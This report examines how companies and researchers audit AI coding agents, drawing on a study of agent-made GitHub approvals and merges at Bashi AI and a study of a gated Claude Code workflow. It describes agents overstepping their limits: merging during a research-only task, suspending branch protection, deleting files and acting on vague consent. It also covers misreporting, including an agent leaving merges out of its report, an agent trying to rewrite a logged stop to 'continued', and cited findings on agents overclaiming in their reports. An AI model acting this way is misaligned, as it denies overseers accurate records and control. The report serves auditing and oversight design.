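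One engineer approved all eight between 17:05 and 17:15 and wrote a review of 459 to 870 characters for each. At 17:16:43 the session that handled merging began to combine the stack from the top down.

| Pull request | Merged into | Merge time (UTC) | Head revision approved before the merge? | Required check started | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1345 | Working branch | 17:16:47 | Yes | 16:21:21 | Yes |
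| 1344 | Working branch | 17:16:56 | No | 17:27:29 | No |
| 1343 | Working branch | 17:17:06 | No | 17:26:08 | No |
| 1342 | Working branch | 17:17:15 | No | 17:25:00 | No |
| 1340 | Working branch | 17:17:25 | No | 17:28:21 | No |
| 1339 | Working branch | 17:17:34 | No | 17:28:53 | No |
| 1338 | Working branch | 17:17:45 | No | 17:28:40 | No |
| 1337 | Main branch | 18:06:44 | Yes | 18:06:05 | Yes |

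Pull request 1345 passes because nothing had changed since its approval and its check. When it merged at 17:16:47, it added a commit to pull request 1344, which gave 1344 a new head revision. The engineer had approved the old one. Nine seconds later 1344 merged too, and added a commit to 1343. Each of the six failing pull requests merged within 11 seconds of getting its new head revision, too soon for anyone to review it or for the tests to finish. All six later passed the required check.

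By 17:17:45 the whole redesign was in pull request 1337, which now changed 1,325 lines in 56 files. Because 1337 targeted the main branch, GitHub dismissed its earlier approval. The engineer approved the new revision at 17:51:59. The required check, "test", ran from 18:06:05 to 18:06:30, and the merge followed 14 seconds later. The check took only 25 seconds because since 7 October it had only collected the results of longer jobs and could not start until they finished.

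None of the eight merges broke the company's rule, and it is reasonable to combine pieces on working branches before reviewing the whole. But the record is misleading. GitHub attributes all seven merges in that minute to the technical lead, although a session planned and carried them out. The six outdated approvals still appear as approvals because GitHub dismisses outdated approvals only where branch protection applies, so anyone counting approvals from an export would include those six.

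The final approval covers the combined change, but it doesn't show how closely the engineer looked at it. The engineer approved it about 34 minutes after the last merge in the stack, which was enough time to read much of the change, but they may not have spent that time reviewing.

### Results by period

Until 27 September, administrators could merge without an approval, and they usually did. From 28 September, the rule requiring approval applied, but the team suspended it for some merges. From 3 October, it stayed in force. The table leaves out 63 pull requests from an automatic dependency updater.

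| Period | Merges | Head revision approved in time | Required check passed in time | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 (26.3%) |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 (69.5%) |
| Enforced, 3 to 16 October | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 (97.8%) |

The rise from 26% to 98% mostly reflects when the company switched the rule on, not people becoming more careful. In the setup period, tests had nearly always passed, but 264 merges had no prior approval from another account, and another 22 had approval only for an earlier revision. Manji doesn't count these merges as violations because the rule did not yet apply to them.

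All 263 merges into the main branch and three releases into production passed in the enforced period. The only failures were the six pull requests in the stack.

A single rate for the whole study would be 411 of 723, or 57%, which would make October look much worse than it was and August much better. Manji recommends reporting each branch separately, and reporting each period separately is just as important here.

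### Who decided the 71

The perfect score on the main branch is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 192 of the 263 merges had a valid approval from an engineer's account. The other 71, mentioned earlier, had only approvals that agent sessions submitted through the lead account.

Manji meant for a session to review each pull request an engineer opened, confirm that the tests had passed on the current revision, and approve it through the lead account. When Manji left the decision to a session, that session had instructions to look for faults. The approving account differed from the author's, which was the only condition GitHub could check.

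The transcripts don't establish who decided to approve the change. They show that a session submitted the approval, and they contain the session's own review of the code, but they don't show whether Manji read the change. Even an instruction from Manji to approve it wouldn't show whether Manji had examined the code or simply accepted the session's advice.

Manji kept no separate record of who decided on the 71 approvals, so the number that agents decided alone could be almost anything from none to 71. In 57 of the 71, the engineer's commits also carried agent labels. An agent had worked on each of these changes and an agent had submitted the approval, but GitHub's record looks like one colleague checking another's work.

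The other 192 merges don't prove human review either. Manji's sessions opened 185 of those pull requests, so the engineers were the main human check on the lead's agents. But the study has no transcripts from the engineers' machines, and one engineer reports using agents to review code.

GitHub's own reviewing agent, Copilot, would have left a clearer record. A company that uses GitHub's option to count Copilot's approvals may be making a mistake, but an auditor can see that Copilot gave them. At Bashi AI, an agent's approval also counted, but it was recorded under a person's name.

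### Suspended rules, false passes and ignored conditions

Of the 18 merges that failed the test during the transition, 16 went into the main branch, one into production as a release, and one into a working branch. Manji counts all except the working-branch merge as violations. Agent sessions had used the lead account's administrator rights to suspend the rule for particular merges and then restore it, mostly during an emergency security repair.

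Thirteen of the 17 violations received approval afterwards, and four never did. Late approval is better than none, since a second person may still find a fault. But rejecting a change is harder once it is in the main branch, because the reviewer has to ask someone to remove it.

Four of the 18 merges also lacked a passing check. On 1 October, a merge script read the pull request's overall status instead of the required check on its latest commit, and recorded all four as passing. The check had failed on three and had not started on the fourth. The rule was suspended at the time, so the script was the only safeguard. None of the four had been approved before merging.

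The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch, so the four changes may have been good. The false record is more worrying, because the change log listed four passes and anyone who reviewed the changes from the log alone would have believed it. Manji found the error by checking GitHub's record of each run. The script now reads the required check itself.

Two approvals on 16 October were conditional, in writing, on fixing a misleading figure before the merge, but both changes merged without the fix. The retrospective test would probably not have caught this, because it checks whether a review counts as an approval and ignores what the reviewer wrote. Both changes merged just after the study's cutoff, so they are not among the 786. A wrong figure that looks right is a serious fault in software that prepares credit decisions, and the engineer later opened a separate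 pull request to correct one of the two changes.

Manji advises putting a condition in a request for changes, which doesn't count as an approval. The engineer could then approve once the fix was made. The company's settings also required people to resolve review comments before a merge, so a condition in one of those comments might have delayed the merge, but only if nobody marked the comment as resolved too early.

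### What the two engineers read

On 18 October, Manji asked each of the two engineers three rating questions and two open ones. They answered privately, but they may have held back some criticism because Manji is their manager and there is little anonymity in a team of three.

Neither engineer fully agreed that they had read and understood every changed line of agent-built pull requests. One rated the statement 3 out of 5 and the other 4. The engineer who gave it 3 explained, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line."

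That engineer also works with review agents, which read the diff, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer reads their findings, checks them against real data or results, and decides what to post and whether to block the change. A person therefore makes the decision, which was not true of some decisions made under the lead account. But a person who checks an agent's findings may miss problems the agent missed.

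The other engineer looks at the tests the agent wrote and watches for unnecessary complexity. Neither engineer was very confident they could tell whether a colleague or an agent had prepared a pull request (2 and 3 out of 5). The engineer who relies on review agents said knowing wouldn't change the review.

The two engineers agreed about when review is useful. One ran a test from an agent-built change five times and saw it fail three times, although it had passed in the automated check. The agent's work was "green by luck", and the fix went in before the merge. The other said review had helped when it compared the change with something outside the diff, such as values at the edge of the allowed range, but had added little when the engineer "read the diff on its own, like a model would". For the rate limit, a reviewer would send the limiter exactly 100 and then 101 orders, or look up real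 traffic, instead of only reading the code.

Review was least useful when an engineer had to approve the same diff again. From 28 September, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals because the head revision had changed. In 29 of these cases, the new commit only merged in the latest main branch. One engineer said that approving an unchanged diff again took "close to zero" effort.

Tying every approval to an exact revision protects against unapproved additions, but it also produces approvals that involve hardly any judgement, and these look the same in GitHub as a careful first review. A merge queue might reduce the number of these approvals because, according to GitHub, the author doesn't have to update the pull request before merging.

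The answers come from two people and can't show how carefully anyone reviewed a particular change. But they do show that a single "Approved" in GitHub may mean an agent read the code, a person checked the agent's findings, and that person then decided to accept the change.

### What an auditor could and couldn't establish

Manji lists the questions an auditor might ask under SOC 2's change criterion, the part of GitHub's record that answers each one, and what that record leaves out:

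| Auditor's question | Where GitHub has the answer | What is missing | What to record as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved the change? | The review's account, state and time | Whether a person or an agent decided, and whether a session submitted the approval | Separate identities for agents, and the session and decision behind each approval |
| Was the approved version the one that merged? | The commit in the review, compared with the head revision | How far the approval covered a change combined from a stack | The destination of every merge, and an approval of the final combined revision |
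| Did the required tests pass first? | The check run's commit, start, finish and result | What the required check contained at the time | The list of jobs in the check for each period, and the exact run a merge script relied on |
| Did anything bypass the process? | The current branch protection settings | Past settings, and merges into unprotected branches | Every change to the settings, with its time and reason, and test results for each branch |
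| Who merged it? | The merging account and the time | Whether a person, a script or an agent did it, and on whose instruction | The session or script, and the instruction it followed |

No auditor has examined any of this yet, but Manji predicts that an audit would cover changes that reached production. The five releases made by 16 October included 43 of the 71 changes whose decider is unknown. The six failures in the stack would fall outside the audit because they went into working branches.

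An auditor who saw only GitHub's record would presumably think the technical lead gave the 43 approvals personally. Manji plans to disclose in the company's description of its system that agents submitted them. This is honest and lets the auditor ask for other evidence, but it can't replace the missing human decisions. The company would do better to have a person look again at the riskiest of the 43 and record a conclusion dated the day of that review.

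The table has no question about why an approver thought a change was safe. The engineers' written reviews may contain some of those reasons, although an agent may have drafted the text.

### Separate identities and other remedies

Manji proposes eight remedies, of which the company had only one in place during the study:

| Remedy | Status at Bashi AI |
|---|---|
| Give each agent role its own identity, count only approvals from people, and let only people change branch protection | Untested |
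| Require someone other than the last person to push changes to approve the latest push | Untested |
| Put the session's identifier in every review and merge message | Untested |
| Decide which branches the rule covers, and extend it to working branches if their merges need evidence | Untested |
| Make merge scripts read the required check on the latest commit | In place |
| Run the retrospective test on a schedule and report results by branch | Run once, for the study |
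| Record every change to branch protection and to the contents of the required check | Untested |
| Ask reviewers regularly what they read and what they rely on | Untested as a routine; Manji asked once |

Separate identities matter most because written instructions had not kept agents within their tasks. In August, a session told to research and take no action merged two pull requests and left them out of its report. Manji later wrote 45 standing corrections for the agents, but technical controls fully enforced only three of them.

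An identity alone wouldn't stop an agent's approval from counting, because on GitHub the permission to open pull requests also lets an account submit reviews. Manji would therefore use a code-owners file, which lists the people or teams responsible for each part of the code. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, an administrator can require a code owner's approval before a merge. If the file lists only people, an agent can still review and comment, but its approval won't satisfy the rule.

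The code-owner review requirement applies only to code that has an owner, so the CODEOWNERS file has to cover the whole repository. The file itself also needs a human owner, or an agent's change to it could merge without human approval. Above all, people must stop lending their logins to agents, because GitHub will count an agent's approval through the lead account as a code owner's.

GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes how GitHub can discount a person's approval of a pull request they asked its coding agent to write. GitHub can do this because it can identify that agent's pull requests. It could not do the same for Bashi AI's sessions, because their work appeared to come from Manji and the engineers.

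The rule about the latest push might have blocked some of the 71 approvals. In some cases the lead account approved the change and also made the last push, to bring the branch up to date. Manji hasn't tested whether GitHub treats that kind of update as a push that needs review.

Adding a session identifier to each review would make the right transcript easier to find. But an identifier written by the agent is only the agent's own claim, and the transcript may be gone after a month. A record of the decision has the same weakness. Manji argues that the record counts as independent evidence only if it arrives by a route the agent can't use, such as an approval from an account that no agent holds.

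This need not slow the company down much. The 71 approvals fell within 14 days, so Manji would have had to submit about five a day personally. Reading the changes properly takes longer than clicking to approve them, but Manji could write a one-sentence reason for approving each risky change and record that an agent had reviewed the rest.

Three days after the study ended, agents were still using the lead account and the working branches remained unprotected. Manji plans to introduce the first four remedies before the auditor tests the company's controls.

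## Checking an agent workflow from the logs the agent kept

*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, by Rodrigo Abdo and Pedro Brom of the Federal Institute of Brasília, studies a Claude Code workflow in which the agent writes most of the records about its own work. Abdo and Brom therefore had less evidence to work with than Manji, who could check the merges at Bashi AI against records that GitHub kept.

Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users. Between 11 September and the end of October 2026 they ran nine pieces of work, which they call features, in seven projects. Four features were software, including a Fortran solver and a video-analysis program. The other five were two book revisions, two sets of research notes and the paper itself. The agents completed 288 of 581 planned tasks. The completion rate is low mainly because the two book revisions were unfinished, and they accounted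 for 291 of the 293 remaining tasks.

### Six stages

Each feature goes through six stages. The right-hand column shows what each might contain for Ada's rate limit.

| Stage | What the agent produces | For the rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision record | One decision, the rejected alternatives, the consequences, and what should prompt a rethink | Limit each customer, not the whole shop, and look again before Christmas |
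| Specification | Requirements, with a source for every technical claim | The shop refuses a customer's 101st order in a minute |
| Plan | The files involved, the side effects, and a way to verify each step | Write the limiter, then connect it to the order handler |
| Tasks | Small tasks, each with a list of files it may change | Task 1 may change only rate_limit.py |
| Execution | The work itself | The code and its tests |
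| Archive | The finished documents, stored away, and lessons for later work | Check wholesale customers before setting a limit |

The user starts every stage. The first four documents each have a status field, which the agent may update only after the user approves the document in words. Execution ends when the agent has ticked off every task.

The decision record comes close to recording the reason for a decision, since it includes the alternatives the user rejected. But the agent writes it after interviewing the user, so the wording may be the agent's.

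Approving small items one at a time gives people something specific to reject. When the agent proposed eight lessons one by one at the end of a feature, Abdo and Brom accepted three and refused five. In another project, they approved all the proposed lessons together. The lessons were different, so the comparison is weak, but it is consistent with the concern that people judge a batch less carefully.

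### The file check

During execution, a coordinating agent hands each task to a new agent, the executor, which sees only that task and a fixed paragraph confining it to the listed files. A pilot by Qu and colleagues, cited by Abdo and Brom, gives some reason to think the paragraph helps. In 76 paired scenarios, Claude Code, running a model called GLM-4.6, went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs when the prompt did not spell out the request's scope, and in none when it did.

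If the executor notices a problem outside its task, it must record the problem without fixing it. These notes are useful only if somebody acts on them. In one book revision, the executor noted during four tasks that the text never referred to two of the figures. The coordinating agent copied each note into the log, but nobody acted on them until Abdo and Brom came across the problem while reading the chapter.

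To catch changes that nobody planned, the coordinating agent lists the path, size and modification time of every file in the output folder before a round of execution. It makes a new list after each block, or group of tasks. After *k* tasks, the check passes if

changed files ⊆ D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ Dₖ

where Dᵢ is the set of files that task *i* declared. In words, every file that changed since the round began must be on the list of some task already executed. If one isn't, the coordinating agent must record it and stop the round, and it must not undo the change by itself.

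Suppose Ada's first task declares rate_limit.py and her second declares a test file. An edit to the discount code would fail the check, but the second task could rewrite rate_limit.py and pass because the first task had declared it. The check also misses anything the agents write outside the folder.

A more basic weakness is that nearly all these controls are instructions to the model they are supposed to constrain. The coordinating agent runs the comparison, judges the result, writes it in the log and decides whether to stop. In *Introducing Consort*, Hartman (2026) calls this "enforcement by persuasion", because the model may ignore an instruction, and contrasts it with controls that the agent cannot edit. Only one control in Abdo and Brom's workflow is clearly of this stronger kind, which is Claude Code's own restriction of the reviewing agent to tools that read files.

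### Eleven flagged checks

The logs contain 247 file checks. The coordinating agent reported undeclared changes in 11 of them, and the check stopped the work in four.

| Where the change came from | Flagged checks | Stopped by the check | What happened in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-sync software | 6 | 3 | Two rounds stopped because a task had failed its own test. In one, the coordinating agent deleted the files without asking, then paused |
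| The coordinating agent, acting on a request or permission given mid-round | 3 | 0 | Work continued, once after the agent had logged a stop |
| A test command that rebuilt files | 1 | 0 | Work continued |
| The executor | 1 | 1 | |

Most of the stops had trivial causes. File-sync software caused three of the four, for instance by setting back the dates on two scripts. The executor caused the fourth by running a syntax check that nobody had asked for, which left cache files behind. Comparing file contents instead of dates would remove some of these false alarms, as Abdo and Brom suggest, though they haven't tried it.

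The mid-round requests show that the workflow has no procedure for approving a new change once a round has begun. When Abdo and Brom asked for such a change, the coordinating agent sometimes made it outside any task, and the check then flagged it. In some features, the agent instead added a numbered amendment to the task list, and they approved it. The amendment seems better because the user can see which files will change before the agent edits them.

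The 11 flagged checks don't account for all the undeclared changes. In the video-analysis project, the coordinating agent regenerated some results outside any task and deleted files without asking. It recorded a clean result for checks that covered such changes. At least three times, in different projects, it created a new starting list that included changes made outside the tasks. In one case, the sync software had moved a whole folder to the trash, and the agent restored the files and created a new list.

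Abdo and Brom describe these cases but don't count them, because they had only one coder to decide questions like whether a change the user had authorised still counts as undeclared. No one can rerun the 247 checks, because the agent saved file lists for whole rounds but not for each block. The only record of a check is usually the agent's own verdict.

### A reply taken as consent

In one of the book revisions, the coordinating agent asked whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. Abdo and Brom replied by asking it to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent took this as consent to replace the figures and added four tasks to the task list they had already approved.

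The coordinating agent then asked the reviewing agent to check the new tasks. The reviewer reported that nobody had approved them and that one of them left a decision to the executor. Within two minutes, the coordinating agent edited the tasks and sent them out without asking the users or requesting another review. Abdo and Brom objected after the figures had changed and ordered the agent to restore the old ones.

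Abdo and Brom combined the transcript, the log and the version history to reconstruct the question, the reply, the added tasks, the warning and the two-minute gap. A log containing only "user approved" would have omitted nearly all of this. However, the records didn't establish what the reply meant. The later objection suggests that the users never intended to replace the figures, but a reader who had only the reply could not be sure which changes "etc." covered. Even with the transcript, Abdo and Brom had to correct their first account of the case after a separate review found that the evidence didn't support it.

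Claude Code's automatic permission check has similar trouble with vague consent. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, and it let through 17% of them, or only about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. One user had said "clean up the PR", which isn't permission to overwrite the branch's history.

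The agent in the book project could have avoided the problem by asking one more question, such as "Replace all the figures in this chapter, yes or no?" The record should then keep the question with the answer. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguishes a confirmation from a grant. In Zhao's invented example, an agent emails a document to a journalist after logging that the user confirmed it in the chat. The firm's policy requires a grant, a permission that a separate server issues after a person approves that recipient and that attachment. The server has no such grant, so the email broke the policy even if the user did click "confirm". In the book project, a grant for the four figure tasks would have required a person to approve those tasks.

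### The stop that the agent tried to rewrite

The other case arose when the coordinating agent restored the old figures outside any task, because its users had just ordered the reversal. Meanwhile, Abdo and Brom's own commits had changed a second chapter's date. The file check flagged the changes and the agent logged a stop, as the rules required.

Seconds later, the agent ran a script to change that verdict to "yes, continued". The script targeted a different row by mistake, so the stop stayed in the log. The agent still checked the next block four minutes later, in the same round, with no message from the users in between.

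From the log alone, Abdo and Brom could have seen that the work continued after a stop. They could identify the attempted rewrite because the transcript for that part of the project survived. If the script had found the right row, the log would have shown an ordinary pass.

Transcripts of the coordinating agent survive for only part of the work in three of the seven projects, so the study can't establish whether an agent successfully rewrote a verdict elsewhere. It also can't establish why the agent did it here. The agent may have reasoned that a change its users had ordered was no reason to stop, and regarded the edit as a correction. That would be a defensible view of the reversal, but the proper way to correct an entry is to add a new one and leave the old one in place.

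### What the reviewing agent's findings measure

The reviewing agent checks each document against a fixed list of defects for its stage. The coordinating agent must fix any "blocking" finding before it hands the document over. In the four projects with surviving reports, 15 of 20 documents had at least one blocking finding in their first review, including every specification and every task list. The most common complaints were technical claims without proof, subjective acceptance criteria, and tests that nobody could run as written. For example, the reviewer would probably have objected that "the rate limiter should be fast" is subjective.

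These results show that the reviewer raised many objections, but they don't show how many were right. Measuring accuracy would take two figures:

- precision = real defects reported ÷ all findings
- recall = real defects reported ÷ all real defects

The reviewer made 508 findings in 111 reports, but Abdo and Brom don't know how many of those were real defects or how many defects it missed. The reviewer had instructions to expect no defects most of the time, yet it gave a clean report only five times. The documents may have been poor, or the checklist may have led the reviewer to report something regardless.

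Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, could measure accuracy by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, including code and technical documents. A reviewer in a fresh session scored 28.6% on F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A score that low means the reviewer missed most of the errors, raised mostly false alarms, or both. It did better than a second review in the session that produced the work (21.7%), but not significantly better than a single review in that session (27.1%).

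More reviews don't necessarily help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes another of Song's experiments, in which a second round increased false positives by 62% and made the results worse overall. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, the coordinating agent requested 30 further reviews of documents whose last report had contained no blocking finding. Six found a blocking problem. Those six may have been worthwhile, but the document had changed between reviews, so it's unclear whether the reviewer had missed the problem earlier or the coordinating agent had introduced it since.

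The reviewer was also less independent than intended. It was supposed to receive only the document's location and stage, but 39 of the 81 surviving prompts contained extra text from the coordinating agent, such as claims that it had fixed earlier problems. Anthropic removes an agent's own messages from the transcript before running its automatic permission check, so that the agent's arguments can't lead to a bad decision. It would also make sense to remove the coordinating agent's comments from a reviewer's prompt.

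Even a reviewer with a clean prompt would usually have been Claude Opus 5, the same model as the agent it was checking. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues that when two agents on the same underlying model agree, their agreement counts as one opinion. That claim is too strong if the fresh session catches something the first one missed, but shared blind spots are a good reason not to count the reviewer's approval as a second person's.

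### Abdo and Brom as their own subjects

The study didn't run the same tasks without the file lists or the checks for comparison. The executor seems to have left only one undeclared change in the output folder, but it might have kept to its files even without the instructions. It also broke other rules. In one feature, it refactored code that nobody had asked it to change and deleted temporary folders without the required confirmation.

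Abdo and Brom designed the workflow, used it and studied it themselves, and nine features can't show how it would perform for anyone else. Claude Code wrote the logs and, under their direction, also did much of the analysis, including classifying where each undeclared change came from. No second person repeated that work. Separate agent sessions audited the manuscript and found unsupported claims, but Abdo and Brom acknowledge that those sessions also relied on models.

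The paper was itself one of the nine features, and no transcript of it survives. The figures for its 29 reviewer reports, about a quarter of the total, come from a record the coordinating agent kept. Abdo and Brom disclose all of this and report many findings that are unflattering to their own design, which makes their account more believable.

### Records that the agent cannot write

Agents can give a false account of their work without elaborately rewriting the record. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tara Research Team, 2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files and compared their final reports with their transcripts. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those runs, it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Together, these figures imply that about 55% of all runs produced a misleading report. A log that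 an agent fills in as it works may be more accurate than its closing summary, but an organisation shouldn't assume so.

Zhao explains why a self-written log is better evidence of failure than of success. An agent that made one undeclared change to a folder and omitted it from the log could leave the same log as an agent that declared every change, so a reader with only the log can't safely conclude that every change was declared. But if the log records an undeclared change, the reader can conclude that one happened, assuming that agents omit actions but don't invent them. By this reasoning, the 11 flagged checks are fairly strong evidence, while the 236 clean ones are much weaker. The good result for the executor depends mostly on the clean ones.

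Signing the log doesn't solve this. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a harness write false records in 28 runs, and its hash chain (a chain of digests like ProofWeave's) verified every time. Careful reading didn't solve it either. When the researchers made one alteration in each of 115 records, human readers noticed 37% of the alterations, and the model that was best at telling altered records from clean ones noticed 49%.

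Checking worked much better with a second record. A separate program logged the messages between the harness and the model, the processes started and the files changed. Comparing this log with the harness's record, using rules fixed in advance, caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 clean records. The runs lasted at most seven minutes, so longer work might be harder to check.

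Dai and colleagues tested records that the harness writes, but in Abdo and Brom's workflow the model wrote the log itself, which makes the log even weaker evidence. The transcript was so valuable in the case of the rewritten stop because Claude Code wrote it, so it included the agent's attempt to change the log. But the transcript is still just one program's account, and an auditor would want to compare it with something else, such as the version history of the files.

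Abdo and Brom had some of this material. Both books were in version control, and for one of them the agent had also saved a file list at the start and end of every round. They write that someone could use these records to recheck each round independently, but they didn't do so.

They suggest, but haven't tested, that ordinary software should run the file check, save a list after every block and impose a stop that the model can't override. Claude Code already has a feature, called a hook, that could run the comparison. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* describes a hook as a command that the program runs at a set point, such as after an edit, whether or not the model would have chosen to run it. Anthropic warns that a hook that protects a file from one kind of edit may not stop other kinds. The hook's settings and log would also have to be somewhere the agent can't change them.

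Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, come closer to this in a project that translates a physics program from Fortran to C++. Their program, CodeScribe, checks each action before running it and stops the agent at a fixed limit. Abdo and Brom report that in the same project, agents exceeded limits that appeared only in the prompt, including one that took 67 steps when its limit was 30.

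Dhruv and colleagues also keep approvals in a file that people write and agents may only read. Their sample configuration states this rule only as an instruction to the agent, so a team that copies the idea should also set the file's permissions. The shared record may still be incomplete, because Claude Code keeps a separate memory folder for each user, which can affect what the agent does. Anyone who wants to explain a run later should save a copy of that folder too.
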